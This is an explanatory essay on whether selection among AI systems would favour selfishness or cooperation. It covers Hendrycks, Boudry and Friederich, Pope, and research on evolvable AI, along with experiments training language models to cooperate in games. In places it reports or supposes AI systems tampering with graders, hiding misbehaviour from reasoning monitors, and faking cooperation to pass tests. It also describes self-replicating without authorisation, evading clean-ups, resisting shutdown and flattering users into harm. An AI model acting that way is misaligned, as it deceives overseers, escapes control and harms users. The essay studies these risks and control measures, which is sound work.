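Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution as a warning. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, the main argument of their book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we are happy to use condoms. Yudkowsky made the same point in an early essay on the website Read the Sequences. Creatures that cared only about passing on their genes would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets became bad for reproduction. Humans instead came to value sex, sweetness and much else directly. AI developers might likewise reward one thing and get a system that values another.

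Yudkowsky and Soares can look inconsistent in how they use evolution. They say that gradient descent differs too much from evolution for us to expect it to produce kindness too, but when they discuss failure, they treat evolution as a guide to what gradient descent will do.

The two arguments are compatible because refuting a general rule takes less evidence than learning how to reproduce a result. Humans are a single exception, but that is enough to refute the claim that a powerful process of selection always produces minds that want what it selects for. To make kindness on purpose, developers would need to know which of the many conditions in human history were necessary and how they worked together. They can't learn that from one case, since all the conditions were present at once. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the claim that "niceness is not particularly canonical"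 from the claim that humans don't pursue genetic fitness.

Critics dispute what the contraception case shows about AI. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that evolution never had a fixed target. It favoured whichever traits helped at the time, while a developer can reward the same thing throughout training. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that humans are an enormous success measured by copies of their genes. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the analogy because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward, whereas AI systems learn about human values during training.

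Counting gene copies does not answer the point about motives, because people who use contraception give up copies they could have had. The objection about a fixed target is stronger, and gives a reason to think developers could do better than evolution did, as long as what they reward stays close to what they want.

The pessimistic argument is also limited because a single case is weak evidence about how often something happens. Humans show that selection can miss its target, but not that gradient descent will usually miss, or that the result will be unkind when it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even among evolved animals, most are not like us, and mention lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs. Yet if empathy, friendship and limited calculation each separately pushed humans towards kindness, then kindness has more than one possible source, and AI training might contain others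 that our ancestors never had.

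## The view that selection among AI systems would favour selfishness

Millidge hopes that competing AI systems would come to value cooperation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also expects competition to shape AI systems regardless of what their makers intend, but he thinks it will favour systems that spread at people's expense. Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine?* largely in reply, arguing that developers can breed AI systems for docility instead.

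Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as a biologist would. A cuckoo that leaves its eggs for other birds to raise is selfish in this sense, whatever it intends. An AI system is selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, such as its weights or design, at the expense of others. A system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even includes AI systems that help people develop successors that are more intelligent but less well understood.

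A definition this broad makes the conclusion easier to reach but less informative. A product that does exactly what its buyers want can still count as selfish if it displaces other people as it spreads. Like the altruism of the sterile ant, this selfishness is defined by effects, so we can't infer from it whether a successful AI system would care about anyone.

### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

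Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and individuals will adapt general models for different purposes. They will also differ in fitness, because people will copy, imitate and use some of them more than others.

For Hendrycks, heredity requires only that each version resemble the one before, so it is enough for developers to reuse data and methods, even if they copy no weights. Web browsers show how a design can spread to a rival product without reproduction. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users as it became incompatible with newer websites, and Microsoft then built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

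Hendrycks also expects AI systems to evolve much faster than animals, because selection depends on the number of generations, not years. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems have a disposition that gives them a 2 per cent advantage each time new systems replace old ones. The disposition would reach half the population after 232 rounds. This would take 5,800 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than four and a half years with weekly replacement. After ten rounds, however, the share would be only about 1.2 per cent. As long as developers release models in a short series, selection among them can change dispositions much only if the advantages are large.

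### Why competition would reward deception and power

A system spreads if it is useful or merely seems useful. Hendrycks points out that developers who try to reward a model for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what people think is true, even when those people are wrong. Systems that are hard to switch off, for example because a business has built its daily operations around them, also tend to last longer. And a system with more money and influence can do more for its owner, which makes other people want one like it.

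Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when this is safe and profitable, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. But being free to break the law helps only an agent that can tell when it is safe to do so. An agent that often misjudges this could lose more from fines and departing customers than it gains, just as someone who decides case by case whether to keep a promise can do worse than someone who keeps them all.

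Companies and armies would also have reasons to stop supervising their agents. Checking every decision is slow and expensive, and it seems unnecessary after months without a mistake. Owners would then set vaguer goals, such as finding new ways to make money, and wouldn't know exactly how their agents were pursuing them. A careful company that refused to do this might lose to a less careful competitor, so Hendrycks thinks it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems.

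Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which later learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger but is much harder to understand. The comparison shows that developers gave up understanding for performance, not that they produced selfish systems. Still, this loss of understanding affects what developers can select, because they can only reject bad dispositions they can detect.

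### Why kinship and reciprocity would not protect people

Hendrycks accepts that evolution has produced a lot of cooperation, but doubts that the mechanisms behind it would lead AI systems to cooperate with people.

Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which can do little for them in return. Hendrycks expects AI systems far more capable than people to gain similarly little from cooperating with us, though they might still reciprocate among themselves.

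Kin selection could make matters worse. Under the rule given earlier, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*. Relatedness *r* is effectively zero between a person and an AI system, so no benefit to the person is large enough for selection to favour helping. Between two copies of the same weights *r* is one, so selection favours helping a copy whenever *b* > *c*. AI systems shaped by kin selection would therefore favour one another. Hendrycks adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not like AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

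Competition between groups has a similar problem. Unless people contributed something, groups made up only of AI systems would do better than mixed ones. This kind of competition also tends to make animals kind to their own group and vicious to others, as chimpanzees are.

Some people hope that more intelligent systems would work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this hope rests on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems would act on them. A system that tried to maximise pleasure in the world might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them.

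Hendrycks and Millidge both think that AI systems may cooperate with one another, and Millidge grants that their cooperation need not include humans. But Millidge expects the traits that selection favours to include something like friendship, while Hendrycks doubts that altruism would last even among AI systems, because selfish ones could exploit it. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems could then end up in perpetual conflict, which would be bad for them too.

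The argument from reciprocity is about a future in which AI systems no longer need people. For now, people provide the chips and electricity that these systems run on, and mostly decide which of them get copied. An AI system that pleases people can spread for that reason alone, so whether selection favours selfishness depends largely on how long people keep this control.

### Breeders and ecosystems

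In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels ask when AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. Control over copying is central to the paper. To evolve in this way, systems would have to multiply as well as meet Lewontin's three conditions. Prompts, learning rules and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) could evolve as well as whole models, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

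Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem* scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whichever variants are copied most become common. A variant might spread by doing good work, but also by stealing computing time or avoiding removal.

Breeding is already a normal method in AI research. Programs such as Promptbreeder make many versions of the instructions given to a language model, keep those that lead to better answers, and vary them again. Another project, AutoML-Zero, started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning.

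The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves its own coding agents, is harder to classify. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Better coding agents are also better at making the next modification. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. Under that paper's definition, the system is therefore a case of breeding.

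### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

Müller and colleagues base their fears about ecosystems partly on experiments with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The ecologist Tom Ray built the best-known example, Tierra, more than 30 years ago. Ray thought that selection by criteria fixed in advance could never be as creative as natural selection, and that programs left to evolve freely would find ways to exploit one another that no person would think of.

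In Tierra, copying errors created variants, which competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes what followed. Shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. They were followed by parasites, which had lost their copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Some hosts became immune, and new programs exploited the parasites. Later some programs began to cooperate, and according to The Brighter Side of News, cheats then invaded the cooperators.

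Avida, built in 1993, gives researchers more control. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers choose tasks, such as adding two numbers, and that programs that succeed get extra processor time, so they copy themselves faster. Each program also has its own protected memory. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, the conflict between them led to more complex abilities.

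The experiments are good evidence that exploitation can evolve without intelligence or intent. This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. They also mention the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

It is much less clear that language models would evolve as Tierra's programs did. Those programs started with little besides the ability to copy themselves, whereas a language model starts out already trained on human writing and as an assistant. Tierra had no equivalent of the reputations and agreements on Millidge's list of conditions, yet some cooperation evolved there. Since none of the programs valued anything, we can't tell from them whether evolved cooperation among AI systems would involve caring.

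### How breeders could lose control

Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why AI might be different. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape their control. The system would still need some reason to try.

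Breeders may also miss rare faults. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out occasional catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails once in a million tasks. A test of 100,000 tasks would miss the fault about nine times in ten, yet the system would fail about ten times a day if it handled ten million tasks daily.

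Trying to remove AI systems that were already evolving could make the survivors harder to remove, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose a program has 100 million copies, and 100 of them can evade a clean-up that deletes 99 per cent of the others. Three rounds would leave about 100 ordinary copies, as many as the evaders. A fourth would leave about one, so nearly all the survivors would be evaders. A clean-up that deleted every copy would leave none to evolve.

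### Systems that copy themselves without permission

Hendrycks thinks that ordinary competition between companies already puts selection pressure on AI systems. As Boudry notes, Müller and colleagues say only that research is getting dangerously close to AI systems that evolve in the Darwinian sense. Their worst predictions are about systems that reproduce without human permission.

In April they wrote that known AI agents were not capable of full self-replication, and that people still provided everything the systems needed to keep running. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cited experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction or without authorisation. They described this as "not yet a consequence of evolution".

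To evolve, AI systems that copy themselves would also have to acquire differences, pass them on and keep finding computers to run on. Most computer viruses copy themselves without evolving. Müller and colleagues worry that AI systems could acquire and pass on differences much faster than animals, because they could inherit what their predecessors had learned, borrow code from elsewhere and design improvements on purpose. If so, the variation would no longer be blind. Such a system might foresee that cheating would bring retaliation, but it might also find new ways to cheat without waiting for a chance mutation.

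### Central control over reproduction

Müller and colleagues mainly recommend that people keep central control over how AI systems reproduce, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says should be "absolute and complete". A system could not deploy itself or move to its own computers without human approval. Developers would track adapters and merged models as if they were genetic material, and would test regularly for deception so that deceptive variants did not spread.

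Complete control would be very hard where developers publish a model's weights, because anyone with the file can copy and change it. The tests for deception also face the problem that Müller and colleagues describe for other imperfect controls. A test that catches only clumsy deception favours models that deceive skilfully. Testing would work best if developers also controlled copying, because they could then withdraw a whole line of models after finding a fault in one.

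Regulators would also need to know when a system had become evolvable enough to require such measures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest looking for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or weights persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting its own code.
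- Something makes some variants more successful than others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding removal.
- It can act on the outside world, for example by using a web browser or renting computers.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to record which version came from which, and would forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision.

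## The view that developers can select for cooperation directly

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems whatever their makers intend. Other writers think those intentions make AI training very different from evolution. Natural selection had no aim. It changed human behaviour only by changing which genes people carried, based on how many children survived. If a forager who shared meat and one who hoarded it each raised two children, selection favoured neither.

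If developers want a system that deals fairly, they can reward fair dealing itself, without waiting until sharing gives an advantage. They choose what a model reads, which of its actions raise its score and which version they release. They can also pause training if they notice that a model has begun to hoard, and train it to hoard less.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023) argues in detail that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. A "sharp left turn" would be a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that left its makers unable to control its values. People who expect one often point to human history, in which a species that had changed slowly for millions of years built cities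 and computers within a few thousand.

Pope replies that the human leap happened because people became able to teach their children some of what they had learned. Evolution adjusts genes slowly, while each animal learns throughout its life and loses nearly all of that learning when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genes get one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Developers can't expect a similar gain, because they already put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the network that results.

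Pope thinks the same two levels explain why people don't pursue genetic fitness. Genes supply a system of rewards, and each person learns what to value from what they encounter. Someone born today learns to want ice cream by growing up with it and enjoying it, rather than by starting with an ancestor's already formed values. Pope therefore treats the ancestor and the modern person as two separate training runs, so the difference between them doesn't show how a trained AI system would behave in new surroundings. Learning within a human lifetime is a closer comparison, since brains and neural networks both learn through many small changes to their connections. A developer who rewards fair dealing would then resemble a parent teaching a child to share.

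*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope claims too much. If humans had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, people would have taken this as a good sign for AI, so the opposite result must be at least a slightly bad sign. How bad depends on how surprising the result is. Suppose someone gives even odds to the pessimistic view that training usually misses its target, and thinks humans had a 90 per cent chance of turning out as they did if that view is correct and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't. Learning how humans turned out should raise their confidence in the view from 50 to 56 per cent. Pope in effect holds that the two chances are equal, because evolution's two levels would have produced creatures like us either way. The objection is sound, but it justifies only a small change of mind unless evolution and AI training have more in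 common than Pope allows.

Pope also argues that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build an inner learner whose rewards took no account of human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. The response points out that the inner learner wouldn't need that large an advantage, only enough to outpace its supervision. Developers have since moved somewhat closer to this arrangement by training models to reason at length. A model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score for its answer. But it starts each problem with what it has already learned, and developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer.

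Children come with drives that their parents did not design, which makes the comparison with a child less reassuring. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the researcher Steven Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience, much as a neural network does. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. Parents who teach a child to share can therefore rely on the child's existing wish for company and approval, while a developer has to supply all the goals and rewards. But developers also don't have to work against inborn drives they dislike. Parents can't remove a child's capacity to enjoy humiliating a rival, but a developer can choose not to reward cruelty.

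*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay that also rejects the simple comparison with evolution, notes that human brains are basically the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone outside the species training them. An AI system that kept learning on its own might also keep changing its ideas and finding new options, and it might lose the wish to be helpful that developers had instilled earlier. The good behaviour of systems that don't yet learn this way can't show whether that would happen. One reader replied that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one should mostly work on the next, which is reassuring as long as developers are still doing the teaching.

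### Breeding instead of wild selection

Comparing AI training to selective breeding keeps the comparison with evolution while allowing for a developer's aims. We judge the breeding of a sheepdog by whether the dog herds sheep, because that is what the breeder wanted, and not by whether it wants as many puppies as possible. The argument from contraception measures people against reproductive success, but developers are more like breeders, and most dogs have turned out well by their breeders' standards.

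Developers also have more precise tools than breeders. A breeder waits for a useful variation and must then accept or reject the whole animal, even if the best herder in the litter also bites. Gradient descent can reward one behaviour and penalise another in the same model. Developers can also explain to a model what they want. A reader of *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* contrasted the detailed specifications that developers give their models with the crude desires for food and comfort that evolution gave people.

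Precise changes in training can still have broad effects. In the experiment with insecure code described earlier, researchers changed one programming habit, and the resulting model talked of taking over the world. Dogs are also friendly in a world that people control. A vastly more capable creature with a dog's affections might decide to create new owners it liked better. Breeding shows that selection can produce animals that treat powerful people well, but breeders have never had to test how those animals would behave if they held the power.

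### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich use breeding to answer Hendrycks. They begin with an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Lewontin's three conditions as a bare minimum and describes populations along many other dimensions, which together make up a *Darwinian space*. These dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck.

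Wild animals are a typical case of natural selection. Other populations are marginal cases, such as empires, which grow at one another's expense but don't have offspring in any clear sense.

Boudry and Friederich consider AI development very different from typical cases of evolution. Living cells correct most of their DNA copying mistakes, leaving at most about one error in ten billion bases copied, and evolution builds on the few that remain. Hendrycks does not explain whether new kinds of AI system would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while evolution mostly takes small steps.

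Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can direct it by designing new variants or by choosing which ones to keep, and choosing matters more than designing. For example, plant breeders sometimes expose plants to radiation to cause random mutations, but they still decide which plants to grow.

### What domestication can and cannot provide

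Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By that standard, today's AI systems are more fully domesticated than house cats, most of which roam freely and choose their own mates.

Dogs, like wild animals, meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs successfully selected for aggression.

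Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection". Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, then says that natural selection usually makes creatures selfish. But the second claim rests on what happens in the wild, where selection is blind. If "natural selection" means anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, then dogs show that it can favour docility. Hendrycks could avoid this objection by limiting the term to blind selection, but has not shown that AI systems undergo that kind. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population evolves either way, but they think what it evolves into depends crucially on which kind of selection it undergoes.

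They are right that meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to make AI systems selfish, but this does not refute Hendrycks's more specific claims about what companies would reward. A company might want an agent that breaks the law without getting caught, just as some breeders wanted fighting dogs.

Hendrycks's broad sense of "selfish" also doesn't help predict a bred animal's character. A cocker spaniel can be affectionate even though one could say that its genes selfishly manipulate people by producing floppy ears.

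Breeding has limits even when breeders know what they want. In a shorter account of the argument, Boudry observes that dogs still sometimes bite after thousands of years of domestication, and cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. Boudry suggests that developers should aim for systems with no instinct for self-preservation at all. Developers have an advantage over breeders because they don't start with a wild animal, though they do train language models on text written by people who feared death.

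Obedience also differs from caring about cooperation. A perfectly obedient agent that negotiates for its owner would cheat a stranger if the owner asked it to, whereas an agent that valued fairness might refuse. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Domestication lets people choose what to select for, and some will choose badly. An army, for example, could select AI systems for killing while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

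Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if people lost control of AI. Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and breed freely, and AI systems that copied themselves without supervision could do the same. Blind selection might then favour dominance and resistance to being switched off. Boudry says that writing the paper changed both their views. He now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution making AI systems selfish but still worries about other disasters.

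If intelligent feral systems planned their own development, evolution would give less reason to expect them to be selfish, but people would no longer be choosing the systems' values.

### Systems that know what people are selecting for

A dog can't work out its breeder's plans, but an AI system might understand exactly which traits its developers want. A selfish system could then pretend to be cooperative until they released it. Boudry and Friederich accept that it would probably try, but reply that the objection threatens to be circular, because a system has selfish motives to hide only if it is already selfish. Natural selection could produce such a system only if each generation became slightly more selfish than the last without the developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

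The reply rebuts the claim that deception explains where selfishness comes from. It does less to show that developers can trust the systems they select, because a system that isn't selfish could still deceive them. It might have picked up an odd preference in training, and behaving well in tests would keep developers from correcting it. Boudry and Friederich mention the argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

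Wanting to score well could be enough to make AI agents cheat or break into computer systems, even if they don't care whether they survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

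Selection can also favour a false appearance when nothing intends to deceive anyone. Take a system that is honest in the situations developers usually test and cuts corners elsewhere. It earns 110 for every 100 that a consistently honest system earns, but developers discover it and discard it with probability *d*, in which case it earns nothing. It does better on average when

110(1 − *d*) > 100,

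which is true if developers catch it less than about 9 per cent of the time. The system needs no hidden plan, or even the idea of a test. It only has to have learned different habits for different situations.

Lo and Zhao reach a related result with a mathematical model of competing AI lineages. In the model, some systems use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. People restrict systems they judge to be self-serving, but sometimes misjudge them. If the penalties are too weak, self-serving systems still do better. If the penalties are too strong, systems can gain more by looking helpful or evading control than by being helpful. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead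 of giving it up.

In the model, helpfulness that people establish through restrictions also declines once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way. The model represents behaviour, not motives, so it can't show whether any system cares about people.

### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes the argument about domestication further. Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. Animals evolved internal signals that correct their behavior before natural selection eliminates them, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model doesn't have to feed itself or fight off rivals, so Heylighen sees no reason for it to want to dominate anyone. Citing Boudry and Friederich, Heylighen concludes that because people select AI systems for usefulness,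 the systems become submissive and *sycophantic*, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear.

This is a plausible account of what users reward, but Heylighen also dismisses the danger that an AI system might seek power to achieve some other goal. Heylighen argues that an agent with a single goal would have to consider an impossible number of steps. Even a game of chess allows about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves. Yet chess programs, whose only goal is to win, beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of those sequences.

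Heylighen also expects language models to avoid unethical plans by default, because the people who wrote their training texts mostly condemned such plans. But the agents' tampering with their grader suggests that this default can fail when a model is trying to earn a score.

Flattery is a serious problem in itself. Heylighen describes cases in which chatbots encouraged people's unhealthy beliefs, and the people became paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves. Chatbots can do this without a hidden motive, because users tend to reward replies that please them, and flattery often pleases them more than being told they are wrong. Developers who want honest chatbots have to reward them for telling unwelcome truths, even when customers prefer flattery.

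## What training AI systems to cooperate has produced

Developers who want AI systems to cooperate can reward cooperative choices directly, or reward each system only for its own gains and see whether cooperation emerges. Researchers have tried both with language models, mostly in small games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A model that cooperates in training might have learned only to pick a certain word in a certain game, or it might have learned a strategy that works with any partner who can retaliate, or it might have come to care how its partner does. Researchers can change the game to find out whether the model learned only the word. It is much harder to find out whether the model is following a strategy or cares about its partner, because both usually lead to the same choices.

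### Rewarding moral choices

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) rewarded cooperation directly in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with rewards based on moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, based on a rule about how to act, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

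With the payoffs given earlier, the utilitarian reward removes the dilemma because cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the model gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the model gets 5 and 2, respectively. The deontological rule is narrower, since it doesn't cover partners who have just defected.

These rewards taught the model to cooperate, even when it had first learned to play selfishly. Some of what it learned carried over to four other games, including the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting together but hunting alone is safer.

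However, the result reversed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions. The model had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer a label, and kept choosing it when it meant defecting. Such a model would appear to transfer its cooperation to any new game that used the same labels. The model's choices also became more random when a prompt gave no payoffs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that moral rewards can change behaviour in training, but weak evidence that the model learned anything as general as concern for others.

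Later work has tried to teach something broader. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that uses worked examples instead of rewards. The researchers define two kinds of player, one purely self-interested and one that also has moral motives. They calculate what each would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, and train OpenAI's GPT-4o to make the same choices, so the method can aim for either kind of player. But the model is trained only on the choices, so it could learn to copy them without acquiring the preferences behind them.

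In *MoralReason*, An and Du train models on moral reasoning as well as decisions. They start with 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and add reasoning that follows particular moral frameworks. They want a model to apply the same framework to scenarios unlike those in its training. Such scenarios would test transfer better than another small game would, though a model could reason well within a framework without accepting it.

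### Rewarding each agent for its own score

Companies will often want an agent to get good results for its own user, and may not reward cooperation at all. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such incentives on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded each player for its own score. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

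The third game added conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, while the other values them at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If they tell the truth about their hands and give every coin to the player who values them more, they earn 100 between them, or an average of 50 each across different hands. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

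All the models became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they at first did better than mutual defection, then drifted towards it. In the coin game, they sent each other truthful messages about which hand they had, then demanded every coin. Being truthful did not put them at a disadvantage, since they made the same demand whatever message their partner sent.

The models had learned from a great deal of human writing, and some cooperated at first, but rewarding them for individual success was enough to undo this. That is a problem for the hope that human writing will make AI systems cooperative. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't account for the fact that a partner who keeps losing will learn to stop cooperating.

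Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' scores, much like the utilitarian reward. These agents cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but greedy agents exploited them badly. The table gives each agent's average score per round in the coin game and includes agents trained with a third method, Advantage Alignment.

| Agent's training | With its own kind | With a greedy agent | With an agent trained on both scores |
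|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Sum of both scores | 49.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 44.9 |

Advantage Alignment takes account of how the other player will learn. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected for the agent. Call this amount *a*, and let *b* be how much better than expected the action was for the partner. Let *h* add up how much better than expected the agent did in earlier rounds. Leaving out the discount that gives older rounds less weight, Advantage Alignment replaces *a* with

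*a* + *βbh*,

where *β* sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose that a generous action costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 3, and *β* is 0.5. If earlier rounds went well and *h* is 2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and training makes generosity more likely. If they went badly and *h* is −2, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes generosity less likely. The agent thus learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who haven't.

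In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with one another, but only 1.0 when Piche and colleagues removed the extra term. In the coin game, they punished greedy partners and resumed cooperating when their partners did. Prompting an untrained model to play this way worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two more complicated games.

These agents also resisted exploitation by opponents trained against them. When Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the small model began to exploit the larger one after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. When they trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher.

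The method sometimes failed. Two of eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, which a company would rarely have if that player belonged to a competitor.

These agents took advantage of unconditional cooperators, which suggests that they had learned a strategy rather than concern for their partners. They averaged 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1 in the coin game, and 134 to 102.7 in the game with hats and books. An agent that cared about its partners would have little reason to take more from one that never retaliates.

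But developers can't simply train agents to be generous to everyone, because greedy agents would exploit them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) let players read one another's strategies and also found that conditional cooperators outscored unconditional ones. An agent could care about its partners and still refuse to let them cheat it, as people do, but none of these rewards distinguishes such an agent from one that cooperates only out of caution.

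### Passing strategies down the generations

Cooperation can also spread among agents without any change to their weights, as customs spread among people. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Each population had twelve agents running on the same model. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, then played twelve rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The recipient got double what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. A donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before that. After the twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their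 own, and the process ran for ten generations.

The agents would do best if they all always gave away everything, finishing with an average of 30,720 units each after starting with 10. But each agent was told to finish with as much as possible, and an agent that kept its units while others gave would finish ahead.

On average, only the Claude populations became more cooperative over the generations. In the best run of each model, the average share that agents donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, but fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One agent in the first generation started by donating 40 per cent, while one in the tenth started at 62 per cent and had detailed rules for giving less to stingy partners.

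Even Claude failed in two of its five runs. In the first generation of those runs, agents gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population ends up in mutual defection unless it starts with enough generosity, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold. Copiers in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier similarly die out unless they are common enough.

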